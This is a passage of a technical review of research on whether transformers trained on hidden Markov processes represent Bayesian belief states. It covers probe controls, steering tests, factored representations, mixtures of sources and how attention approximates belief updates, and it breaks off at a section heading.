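$$P(\text{next token is } k) = 0.114 + 0.659\, b_k.$$

As with Chedid's two coins, finding the belief in the final vector is therefore not evidence that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token.

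The linear form of the representation is a more informative result, because the network doesn't need the probabilities in linear form. Its output layer computes scores, which are the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. Suppose the first state has probability $b$ and the other two share the rest equally. As $b$ rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and then to 1, the score of A minus the score of B rises from 0 to 0.91 and then to 1.92, which is nearly a straight line. But as $b$ falls from 1/3 to 0, the difference falls to −1.36, where a straight line would give −0.96. A probe with access only to the scores would recover a triangle with slightly bulging sides. Recovering the nearly exact triangle found in the experiment takes a little more information from the activations.

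### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

For their second experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process in which different beliefs often give the same next-token odds. Random–Random–XOR, or RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are equal. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states. An observer who knows the position in the cycle gives 0 and 1 equal odds before each random bit, but only before the second will the next bit determine the one after it.

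No single layer of the trained network represented the RRXOR beliefs well. Shai and colleagues recovered them with a linear probe after joining the vectors from all layers at a position into one long vector. The distances between pairs of recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between the correct next-token odds with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. In Mess3 both comparisons gave a high $R^2$, because the formula above makes every distance between odds 0.659 times the distance between beliefs.

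The network trained on RRXOR holds information about later tokens that it doesn't need to predict the next one, but not in any single vector. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' theorem that a perfect predictor can lack a belief state in its final hidden state. Training didn't have to produce a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without one.

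However, the joined vector makes the fit easier. Four layers of 64 numbers give the probe at least 256 inputs, and RRXOR can produce only some of the 2,046 strings of up to ten bits. With so many inputs and so few contexts, the probe might fit fairly well even on a random network. Shai and colleagues report cross-validation and shuffling only for Mess3, but for RRXOR they show that the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved, so at least part of the fit came from training.

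Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) report a better control in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on four processes and ran the same probe on randomly initialised networks. One process, FRDN, has only two tokens, so a single number gives its next-token probabilities. Its belief state has three degrees of freedom, so those probabilities can't determine it. For all four processes, the probe closely matched the true belief states using the combined activations of the trained transformer's layers, but did poorly on the random networks with the same number of inputs.

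FRDN and two of the other processes also have no finite HMM. The paper's title refers to the mathematics of the smallest models that generate these processes, but the networks themselves are ordinary. The processes' belief states are short vectors whose entries are not probabilities of hidden states, much like the predictive state representations of Singh and colleagues. For the process called Bloch Walk, three numbers are enough, one of them fixed. During training on it, the probe's root mean squared error fell by more than 80% from its value in the random network. The networks evidently learned a compact description of a process for which an HMM would need infinitely many states.

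Riechers and colleagues also tested a rival description, in which the state is the last three tokens. Similarities between pairs of contexts, as recovered by the probe, matched the true belief states with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for the rival description. This doesn't prove that the networks do more than store recent tokens, because the rival description gives every combination of three tokens its own coordinate. A network that stored the three tokens side by side would contain the same information and still fail the test, because no linear map turns three separate tokens into a code for their combination.

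The recurrent networks in the study represented the same geometry as the transformers, although theory requires it only of the recurrent ones.

### Training for a hundred times longer

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) asked whether the representation keeps improving with longer training. He trained 16 transformers on Mess3, with the same design as the original and about 142,000 parameters each, for 10 million steps instead of one million. Throughout training, he recorded how far the next-token loss exceeded that of an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the error of a linear probe on sequences not used to fit it.

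Both errors fell smoothly and roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training divided the error by a similar factor. In the plots, the fractal became steadily sharper. Farrugia-Roberts is cautious about the exact form of the curves, which seem to have several stretches with different slopes. He also points out that the two errors falling together doesn't show that better beliefs caused the better predictions.

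He then trained a single network for 100 million steps. The probe's error kept falling for about the first 30 million steps, then rose, and had apparently begun to level off by the end. If the network were slowly approaching the exact Bayesian beliefs, the error should have kept falling.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching something else. A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact belief for this process, a point for which he cites *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*. Training may therefore lead to a nearby representation that the network can realise. Collect the relevant activations for a large batch of sequences into one long vector. Let $\gamma(n)$ be this vector after $n$ training steps, $\alpha$ the representation it converges to, and $\beta = \alpha + \delta$ the exact beliefs, coded in the same way.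 If the squared distance to $\alpha$ falls as a power law, $A n^{-E}$, the squared distance to the exact beliefs is

$$\lVert \beta - \gamma(n) \rVert^2 = A n^{-E} - 2\,(\gamma(n)-\alpha)\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

Early in training, the first term is much larger than the others, so the error looks like a power law. At the end, only $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ remains, so the error plateaus. In between, the error can dip below the plateau if the network passes close to $\beta$ on its way to $\alpha$. For example, in one dimension, if the network starts at 1 and moves towards 0, and the exact belief is at 0.1, the squared error starts at 0.81, falls to zero as the network passes 0.1, and rises to 0.01 as it settles at 0.

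Farrugia-Roberts developed this model at about 50 million steps, after he had seen the error start to rise, and it correctly predicted that the error would later level off. The model doesn't match the curve numerically, at least in its simplest form, and only one network has been trained for this long. If the explanation is right, though, a linear probe on a well-trained transformer finds an approximation to the belief state, and more training would not remove the remaining error. Training optimizes predictions, and in a network with limited capacity, the weights that predict best may not be the ones that represent the true beliefs most accurately.

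### An untrained network does about as well

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* poses the most serious challenge to this line of work. It uses an HMM with four hidden states and six tokens, in three versions that differ in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. For example, the first state emits its most common token with probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium one and 0.24 in the hard one. The study trained five two-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream on each version. It then fitted linear probes to predict the beliefs from the trained network's activations, from those of an untrained network of the same design, and from the last four tokens alone.

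| Version | $R^2$, trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true belief and the probe's estimate. It is small in the hard version because the tokens there carry so little information that all beliefs stay close to the average, and even a poor probe can't be far off. The untrained network does about as well as the trained one in every version, and the raw tokens match or beat both. The $R^2$ of 0.925 is therefore not the strong evidence of a belief state that it would normally seem to be.

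Four tokens are enough because old evidence quickly loses its effect on beliefs in a process like this, which is the filter stability that Akman and colleagues rely on. Also, when each token carries little evidence, Bayes' rule is almost additive, meaning that a token shifts the belief by about the same amount whatever came before it. A linear probe on the raw tokens can compute such a sum, which probably explains why the tokens have their largest advantage in the hard version.

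An untrained transformer also preserves much of this information. The residual stream starts with a vector for the current token, and attention with random weights adds a mixture of the vectors for earlier tokens. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show more generally, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough random network. In their simulation, the input depended on two hidden variables, and a probe could read both almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 units.

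To separate learned structure from this effect, Kutluozen and colleagues propose reversing the regression to measure how much of the variation in the activations the hidden variables explain. In networks with 1,024 units, the hidden variables explained about 20% of the variation when the network was random, 78% when it was trained, and 99% when it was trained with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe gave a nearly perfect score to all three. A high score in the reverse test means that the variables dominate the representation, which is a stronger finding than that they can be recovered from it. But a low score doesn't prove that training had no effect, because a network can use a variable that accounts for only a small part of its activity.

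Researchers have found the same problem with probes in other fields. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that generates candidate drug molecules. When predicting how drug-like a molecule is, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the paper concludes that its probes were insensitive to what the network had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every probe with the same probe on many random versions of the network, and counting only the improvement over those.

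### How much the objection proves

By this standard, an $R^2$ of 0.8 or 0.9 for beliefs is not evidence of learning. But this doesn't show that transformers fail to learn beliefs, because the networks in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* had very little training. They made at most 30 passes over 1,200 sequences of 40 tokens, in batches of 256. This is about 150 training steps, compared with a million for Shai and colleagues.

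Training stopped as soon as the loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal Bayesian predictor's. In the hard version, a network could reach that target without using the context at all. The published probabilities imply that even a predictor that knew the current hidden state would gain only about 0.019 nats per token over one that ignored the context and always gave the average frequencies of the six tokens. The hard-version networks ended up 0.0190 nats above the ideal on average, no better than a network that ignored the context would do. We therefore can't use the hard version to learn what training does to beliefs, and the comparison has to rest on the other two versions.

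The evidence from longer training suggests the opposite. In the Mess3 experiment, the early checkpoints serve as a nearly untrained control, and the probe's error fell substantially as training continued. Riechers and colleagues also compared trained and random networks on Mess3, and again the random networks fitted poorly. The precision of the fit matters too. Given how widely beliefs vary in Mess3, an error of 0.0004 corresponds to an $R^2$ above 0.99. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.9 would recover the outline of the triangle but blur the fractal inside it. It's quite possible that a probe can recover the rough version from even an untrained network and that only long training adds the detail.

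Neither Mess3 study measured how well a linear probe does on the raw tokens, which was the strongest baseline in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. This probe should do worse on Mess3, because Mess3 tokens carry strong evidence and Bayes' rule is therefore far from additive. The Mess3 experiments also differ from those in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* in several ways besides the amount of training, including the number of layers, the length of the sequences and the process itself. Training the networks of *Markovian Circuit Tracing* for a million steps would take little compute and would show which difference matters.

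### Clusters, transitions and swaps

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* does find an effect of training in a different test, which checks whether the activations fall into groups that behave like the hidden states. An algorithm sorts the activation vectors into four clusters, and labelled data then show which cluster best matches which hidden state. Counting how often the activations move from one cluster to another between consecutive tokens gives an estimate of the HMM's transition probabilities, and the estimate's divergence from the true probabilities measures its error.

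The clearest sign of learning came in the medium version, where the error was 0.221 for the trained networks and 0.271 for the untrained ones. The trained network did better in all five runs, and randomly shuffled cluster labels gave an error of 0.355. In the easy version, the trained and untrained networks had about the same error (0.114 and 0.120), because the tokens nearly reveal the state and so the input already has the right clusters. In the hard version, the trained networks did no better than random labels. The tokens there carry almost no information about the state, so four clusters are a poor description of any predictor's beliefs.

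The clusters also matter for the output. In one test, replacing the activation vector at a position with one from another sequence changed the next-token probabilities more when the replacement came from a different cluster. In the easy version, the change was 0.009 for a replacement from the same cluster and 0.236 for one from a different cluster. The corresponding figures were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium version, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard version, where the difference was tiny but consistent across runs.

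A second test replaced the activation with the average of a cluster and compared the output with the token probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the medium version, using the right cluster reduced the divergence from 0.385 to 0.188, while using a wrong one gave 0.394. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters gave equally good matches.

These interventions show that the network's predictions depend on what distinguishes the clusters, but not that those differences represent beliefs about the whole future. If the layers are numbered in the usual way, the vectors come from the output of the second layer, which is the last, so a change there can affect only the next-token prediction. Clusters of contexts with similar next-token odds would give the same results in both tests.

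### Steering with the probe

*Pretty Linear Liars* ran the causal test missing from the Mess3 experiment, using the original trained network. It fitted a probe to the final activations for all sequences of up to eight tokens. It then shifted an activation just enough to change the probe's reading from one belief to another, and checked whether the next-token probabilities changed to those the new belief implies.

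With an ordinary regression like that of Shai and colleagues, the shift had almost no effect. This probe recovered the fractal almost perfectly, but it relied on directions that the network doesn't use. A second probe, fitted by ridge regression, had about forty times the squared error in reading the beliefs (0.0040 instead of 0.0001) and visibly distorted the triangle. But shifts along its directions changed the predictions mostly as they should, and the steered predictions had a squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe.

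The reason lies in how regression distributes its weights. Take the directions in which the activations vary independently of one another. Along a direction with variance $\sigma_v^2$, whose covariance with the belief is $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, even a trace of correlation with the belief then produces an enormous weight. On Mess3, more than 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$. A moderate penalty suppresses such directions. The best value of $\lambda$ has to come from the steering test itself, because by the measure of reading accuracy no penalty always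 looks best on these data.

Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem either. On sequences left out of the fit, the ordinary probe read the beliefs about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but the ordinary probe's directions still had no influence on the output. The 20/80 split in the original experiment could therefore show that the beliefs were reliably present, but not that the probe had found the directions the network uses.

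We should perhaps even expect the distortion in the ridge probe's triangle, because whatever directly controls the output at this point has to control the scores, and the scores for Mess3 form a triangle with bulging sides. The finer information that straightens the sides could then be real but of no use for the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* does not determine the source of the weak correlations.

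The successful steering is also limited evidence, because it was done just before the output layer, on a process whose next-token probabilities determine the belief. Changing the belief there is the same as changing the next-token probabilities. Testing whether a transformer relies on a belief about the further future would require changing the belief in an earlier layer, where the change can still affect later positions, on a process such as RRXOR, and checking the predictions for the tokens that follow.

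## How compact the learned belief states are

A probe that recovers a belief from an activation vector doesn't measure how much else the vector contains. The learned belief state would be minimal only if all histories with the same distribution over future tokens produced the same vector.

### Why no trained transformer merges histories exactly

Transformers almost always fail that strict standard. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that any two different prompts almost surely have different final vectors at their last token. For a given pair of prompts, the weights that would make the two vectors identical form a set of zero volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in that set, and the probability is still zero after any finite number of training steps. The proof assumes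 smooth activation functions and doesn't cover weights rounded to a coarse grid. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

Hu and colleagues' predictor, which uses one vector for both A and B, therefore exists, but ordinary training will almost surely never reach it exactly. Training can still come very close, because the theorem doesn't limit how near or far apart distinct vectors are. Two histories with the same future might have vectors that differ by a millionth, or by as much as any other pair. The theorem also applies to untrained networks, so it can't be used to tell what a network has learned. A more useful measure of compactness is the share of the variation among activation vectors that reflects differences that matter for predicting the future.

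### Random walks with a fixed destination

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) takes this measurement on a process with a simple belief state. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid, takes 20 steps, and must end at a given point. Each token is a move left, right, up or down. All paths that reach the destination are equally likely, so an observer only needs to know where the walker is and how many steps it has taken to predict the remaining moves. After seven moves, there are 16,384 possible histories but only 64 possible positions. No two of these positions have the same future, because the remaining moves must add up to the displacement from the current position to the destination. Position and step count are therefore the minimal belief state.

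The study trained transformers with one or two layers on three versions of the process: one with a single destination, one with two possible destinations, and one with obstacles. It then fitted a linear map in the reverse direction, from the belief state to the activations, as Kutluozen and colleagues recommend. The map's inputs were three numbers: the walker's average horizontal and vertical displacement per step, and the logarithm of the number of steps. Just after the first attention operation, these numbers accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations. That operation had already removed nearly all information about the order of the moves, because the attention head averages over past moves almost uniformly and an average doesn't depend on order.

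Later layers turned this representation into one closer to the next-step probabilities. The version with obstacles shows how the two differ. At three points on the grid, the walker can only move up or down, with the same odds at each point. Only one of the points is the destination, so their longer futures differ. The vectors for the three points were still distinct after the first attention operation. The study describes this as a small residue of unfinished compression, which is right if the goal is only to predict the next step, but any belief state has to make the distinction to predict the whole future.

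The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted as well as the transformers. Their hidden states contained the same three numbers, but these accounted for only part of the variation. Recurrent networks have to carry a belief state forward, yet they mixed it with more unrelated variation than the transformers did, which don't need to form one. However, the task is unusually easy for attention, because the moves determine the walker's position exactly, leaving no uncertainty about the current state, and a plain average is enough to find it.

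### One joint belief or several separate ones

When an uncertain state has several parts, a network can represent its belief about them in different formats, some of which need far more dimensions than others. Five hidden parts that change side by side, each with three possible states, have $3^5 = 243$ combinations. A joint belief gives a probability to each combination, and since the probabilities add up to one, it varies in 242 dimensions. A separate belief about each part has three probabilities, two of which are free, so five such beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. With ten parts, a joint belief needs 59,048 dimensions and separate beliefs need 20.

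If the parts are independent, the ten numbers contain the same information as the 242, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. The joint belief then lies on a ten-dimensional surface that curves through all 242 dimensions. Both formats are equally minimal in the information they keep, but the joint format occupies 242 directions of the residual stream, while the separate format occupies ten.

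Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give a condition under which separate beliefs lose nothing. The observer's starting belief must be a product of separate beliefs, and the matrix for every token must split into one matrix per part:

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. The condition means that an observer who has seen the token can update their belief about each part separately. The parts are conditionally independent given the token. They can still influence each other, but only through the information in the token.

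Keeping a separate belief about each hidden variable can lose information needed for prediction. Suppose there are two hidden bits that never change, and every token shows whether they match. After one token, the observer still has even odds for each bit but knows whether they match, and so knows every future token. Separate beliefs would contain only the even odds for each bit, and would give even odds for the next token too. The missing information, exactly one bit here, is called the total correlation, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint belief and the product of the separate ones.

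### Five processes behind 433 tokens

To find out which format networks use, Shai and colleagues combined three copies of Mess3 with two copies of Bloch Walk, another process whose belief has two free numbers. At each step, each Mess3 copy emits one of three sub-tokens, and each Bloch Walk copy emits one of four. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ combinations has its own arbitrary token, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The network receives only these tokens, and nothing in the input marks, for example, tokens 17 and 203 as sharing a sub-token.

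The researchers counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the last block's output. The predicted count for a joint belief is 135 rather than 242, because many of its directions vary very little.

| Representation | Dimensions for 95% of the variation |
|---|---|
| Predicted for a joint belief | 135 |
| Predicted for separate beliefs | 10 |
| Transformer before training | about 100 |
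| Transformer, independent parts | 11 |
| Transformer, each part depending on earlier ones | 10 |
| Simple recurrent network, 32 units | about 10 |
| Simple recurrent network, 64 units | about 16 |

The main transformer's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint belief. A network with 480 dimensions gave similar results, which rules out lack of room as the explanation. In the version with dependent parts, the sub-token of one process selected the parameters of the next process, so the parts influenced each other, but the condition for lossless factoring still held.

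Shai and colleagues also tested whether the separate beliefs occupy different directions. They varied the sub-tokens of one process while holding the others fixed, and measured how many dimensions the activations used. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, while the activations from all five tests together used 12. The two numbers would have been equal if the processes had shared no directions, so the subspaces are close to orthogonal but not perfectly so. The two Bloch Walk copies needed up to four dimensions each, instead of the theoretical two.

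The final vectors might be factored, and so have low dimension at the last block, because of the output format, whatever the network does earlier. When the parts are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five sub-token probabilities. The token's score is the logarithm of that product, so it is a sum of five terms. Across all contexts, the correct scores vary in at most 12 dimensions, ignoring any constant added to every token's score, which doesn't change the probabilities. A linear output layer can easily produce these sums from vectors that represent the parts separately, but it can't calculate them exactly from a joint belief.

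The network's first layer offers better evidence. After training, the table that assigns a starting vector to each token also had only about 12 dimensions of appreciable size, and different dimensions sorted the tokens by the sub-tokens of different processes. The untrained table had no such structure, so the network had learned to find and separate the hidden sub-tokens before applying attention.

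A linear probe for the joint belief has to recover products of the separate beliefs, which a linear map can't compute from them. The probe could therefore do badly on a network that stores all the information in factored form, so a poor fit to the belief over an HMM's hidden states doesn't prove that the network has no belief state.

### Factoring when it loses information

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues gave each token a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one, varying $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.5. This noise creates correlations between beliefs about the five processes, which separate beliefs about each process can't fully represent. If a token is surprising given what the observer believes about one process, it was probably noise, so the observer should also discount it as evidence about the other four.

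At every noise level, the networks' activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly spread into more dimensions as the loss continued to fall. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward factored representations, even when these make prediction worse, and move away from them only under sustained pressure from training.

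But there may be a simpler explanation. Even in noisy data, the separate beliefs probably account for most of the predictable structure, and the correlations between them add less. If a network learns the strongest patterns first, it will pass through a factored stage even without a specific bias toward factoring. To separate the two explanations, one could train a network on data in which the correlations matter more than the separate beliefs, as in the example with two hidden bits.

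In the noise-free processes, as in the original Mess3 experiment, the next-token probabilities determine the beliefs. Those experiments therefore show how networks arrange the information they need to predict the next token, but not whether they keep additional information.

### States that are not probabilities

Some processes allow a different kind of compact representation. In an ordinary HMM with more than three hidden states, beliefs lie in a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, with one corner per state. Simplex (2025), the research group of Shai and Riechers, writes in a progress report that its first results had implied that activations should lie within such a shape. Riechers and colleagues show that other shapes are possible, such as a disc where every point on the edge is a state of complete certainty.

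They use generalised HMMs, which update in the same way as an ordinary HMM, by multiplying the current vector by the matrix for the token and dividing by the token's probability. But the entries of the vectors and matrices do not have to be probabilities and may be negative. The only requirement is that the resulting probabilities of all strings of tokens are valid.

Bloch Walk is an example. Its state is a point $(a, b)$ in a disc of radius 1, starting from the centre. With the parameters from the factoring experiment, its four tokens have the probabilities

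$$P(0) = 0.25 + 0.15b, \quad P(1) = 0.25 - 0.15b, \quad P(2) = 0.25 + 0.15a, \quad P(3) = 0.25 - 0.15a.$$

If the token is a 0, the new state is

$$a' = \frac{-0.2a}{0.25 + 0.15b}, \qquad b' = \frac{0.15 + 0.25b}{0.25 + 0.15b}.$$

For a 2, the same rule applies with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Starting from $(0, 0)$, a 0 moves the state to $(0, 0.6)$, where another 0 has probability 0.34 and a 1 has probability 0.16. If a 2 comes next, the state becomes $(0.6, -0.48)$. A 0 then has probability 0.178 and a 1 has probability 0.322, so the 2 has made a 1 more likely than a 0. Two numbers are enough to keep updating the state and predicting the next token indefinitely, but no HMM with finitely many states can produce exactly the same statistics.

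These formulas also describe a qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, if someone repeatedly measures it in a certain way and records each result as a token. "Quantum" refers only to this description here, since the networks are ordinary programs on ordinary computers and represent $a$ and $b$ with ordinary numbers. Riechers and colleagues also use a process called Moon, which they call "post-quantum" because no finite quantum system can generate it either, although a three-dimensional generalised HMM can.

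Neural networks also cannot replace quantum computers in this way. A generalised HMM for a system of $N$ qubits may need up to $4^N$ dimensions. Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating a quantum computer large enough to break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, would take at least $2^{4001} - 2$ artificial neurons, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Riechers and colleagues used probes to recover these small geometries from trained networks, but the probes didn't measure how much else the networks stored. The factoring experiment is more informative about that, because its networks used about four dimensions per copy of Bloch Walk, slightly more than the smallest description needs.

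### Mixtures of sources

Language models are trained on text from many sources, such as forum threads and instruction manuals, and each document normally comes from just one. Such data is non-ergodic, meaning even a very long sample from one document doesn't reveal the statistics of the whole collection. A reader has to infer both which source produced the document and what state that source is in.

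Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, work out the belief state for such mixtures. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the current probabilities of two sources, and let $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ be the beliefs about the hidden state if one or the other is the true source. The full belief places the two weighted vectors side by side:

$$\eta = (w_A\,\eta_A,\; w_B\,\eta_B).$$

Each source's belief is updated as if the other source didn't exist. The new weight $w_A$ is proportional to the old one times the probability that source A gave to the latest token, and B's weight is updated the same way. As evidence for A accumulates, the part of the vector for A grows to full size and the part for B shrinks towards zero. Ray and colleagues call this telescoping.

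They tested the prediction on sequences of 127 tokens, each from one of two versions of Mess3 with different parameters. Both versions use the same three tokens, so no single token identifies the source. The full belief has five free numbers, two for each source's hidden state and one for the weight between the sources, while the next-token probabilities have only two. For example, if each source's three hidden states are equally likely, each token has probability one third whatever the weight, but the weight still affects the probabilities of longer strings.

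A linear probe recovered the five-dimensional belief from a four-layer transformer with an $R^2$ of about 0.985 on held-out contexts, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. This is stronger evidence than the single-source Mess3 experiments, because the network kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token. The probe also needed only the residual stream after the third block, whereas the RRXOR probe had to combine all the layers. However, the experiment didn't include a probe on the raw tokens for comparison, and an overall $R^2$ doesn't show how much of the fit comes from identifying the source and how much from the finer detail of its hidden state.

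The geometry was cleanest in networks that started training with small random weights. Theorists associate small starting weights with training that reshapes a network's internal features, rather than leaving them mostly random and adjusting how the network combines them. How compact a learned belief state is may therefore depend on the size of the starting weights, which has nothing to do with the data.

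### Information that has stopped mattering

In a mixture, the identity of the source stays relevant to the end of the sequence, but other information can expire earlier. *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trained small transformers on sequences in which a hidden coin toss affected the process for a while and then stopped mattering. A minimal belief state would drop the result of the toss at that point, but the trained network's residual stream still contained it long afterwards.

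Once the coin had expired, removing the direction in the activations that distinguished its two outcomes did not make the predictions worse. Removing it earlier sharply increased the loss. The network had therefore used this information and then kept it after it was no longer useful for prediction.

The post then tests whether narrowing the residual stream makes the network forget. With one coin it didn't, probably because attention can recover the result from earlier tokens, so a narrow vector doesn't really limit memory. When the sequences contained many coins that mattered at different times, the narrower networks did lose expired information, starting with the oldest. The post describes this as a preference based on age, but the oldest coins had also been useless for longest, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It is also a single informal study of toy networks. Its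 main finding is still easy to accept, because the training loss doesn't penalize storing useless information when there is room for it.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, suggest how such information gets into a model's vectors. Training can shape the vector at a position in three ways, which they call direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing. Direct learning changes the vector to improve the prediction at that position. Pre-caching changes it to improve later predictions that read from the position through attention. Circuit sharing changes it as a side effect of learning something useful at other positions, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

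The researchers tested the last two routes with sequences whose first half is random and whose second half consists of the tokens that were most frequent in the first. During the first half, tracking the most frequent token so far doesn't help a network predict the next one, but ordinary training still produced a representation of the most frequent token there. This representation was weakest when the researchers both blocked the training signal from later positions and gave the two halves separate weights. Removing either restriction made it stronger.

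Pre-caching can explain why a network stores more than the next token requires when later predictions will use the extra information, as in the mixture of two Mess3 processes, but not why it keeps information about an expired coin, which no later prediction needs. Circuit sharing might explain this, because the network applies the same weights after the coin expires as it does while the coin's result matters. If so, a network with separate weights for the positions after the coin expires should retain less of that information. The forum experiment did not test this.

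## How attention computes a belief from past tokens

Bayes' rule computes each new belief from the previous one, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once, and its attention can only add up contributions from them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* examines how a single-layer network can still approximate the Bayesian belief.

The paper's networks have a 64-dimensional residual stream and a single layer, which consists of attention with one or two heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so all information about earlier tokens arrives through one round of attention. The researchers trained a separate network on each of many versions of Mess3, which differ in $x$, the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and $\alpha$, the probability that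 a state emits its favourite token.

### Adding up separate corrections

In a one-layer network, the value vector at a position can depend only on the token there and the position itself, so each past token must contribute to the belief independently of the others. The paper derives the belief that results from this restriction.

Before any token arrives, the belief is the stationary distribution $\pi$, which gives each state of Mess3 a probability of 1/3. Now suppose an observer sees only one token, $z_s$, at position $s$. Bayes' rule gives a belief $p_{z_s}$ about the state at that moment. By position $d$, the process has made $d-s$ more moves, which turn this belief into $p_{z_s} T^{d-s}$, where $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between hidden states. The difference between this and $\pi$ is the correction that the token calls for on its own. The constrained update adds up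 these corrections for all tokens so far:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left(p_{z_s} T^{d-s} - \pi\right).$$

For Mess3, the powers of $T$ reduce to a single number. If a state has probability $b$ now, its probability after one move is $(1-2x)b + x(1-b)$, which equals $x + (1-3x)b$. Subtracting 1/3 gives $(1-3x)(b - 1/3)$, so every move multiplies the distance from the stationary distribution by $1-3x$. With $x = 0.15$ this factor is 0.55, and

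$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} 0.55^{\,d-s}\left(p_{z_s} - \pi\right).$$

This has the same form as attention. Each past token contributes a vector that depends only on the token, with a weight that depends only on its distance. (The paper also gives a shorter formula, which normalises the matrices differently. In this setting its corrections point in the same directions but are 29% shorter, a difference that a linear map can absorb.)

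### A worked example

The paper illustrates the process with the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, for $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Each state emits its favourite token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. A single 0 therefore gives the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and its correction is +0.267 for state 0 and −0.133 for each of the others. After the fifth token, the sum is as follows, with small rounding differences:

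| Contribution | Weight | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary distribution | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Fifth token, 0 | 1 | +0.267 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| Fourth token, 2 | 0.55 | −0.073 | −0.073 | +0.147 |
| Third token, 1 | 0.303 | −0.040 | +0.081 | −0.040 |
| Second token, 1 | 0.166 | −0.022 | +0.044 | −0.022 |
| First token, 0 | 0.092 | +0.024 | −0.012 | −0.012 |
| Sum | | 0.489 | 0.239 | 0.272 |

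The sum compares with the exact Bayesian belief like this at each step:

| Tokens so far | Additive sum | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0 1 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 |
| 0 1 1 | 0.207, 0.706, 0.086 | 0.174, 0.695, 0.131 |
| 0 1 1 2 | 0.131, 0.405, 0.464 | 0.170, 0.369, 0.461 |
| 0 1 1 2 0 | 0.489, 0.239, 0.272 | 0.491, 0.237, 0.271 |

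The near-perfect agreement in the last row is partly luck, since the earlier rows are off by up to 0.045. The method does worst on repetitive sequences. After a long run of 0s, the sum gives state 0 a probability of 0.926, while the exact belief is 0.818. The sum is too high because every 0 has the same initial effect whatever came before it, whereas under Bayes' rule a token that confirms what the observer already believes changes the belief only a little.

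### What the trained network does

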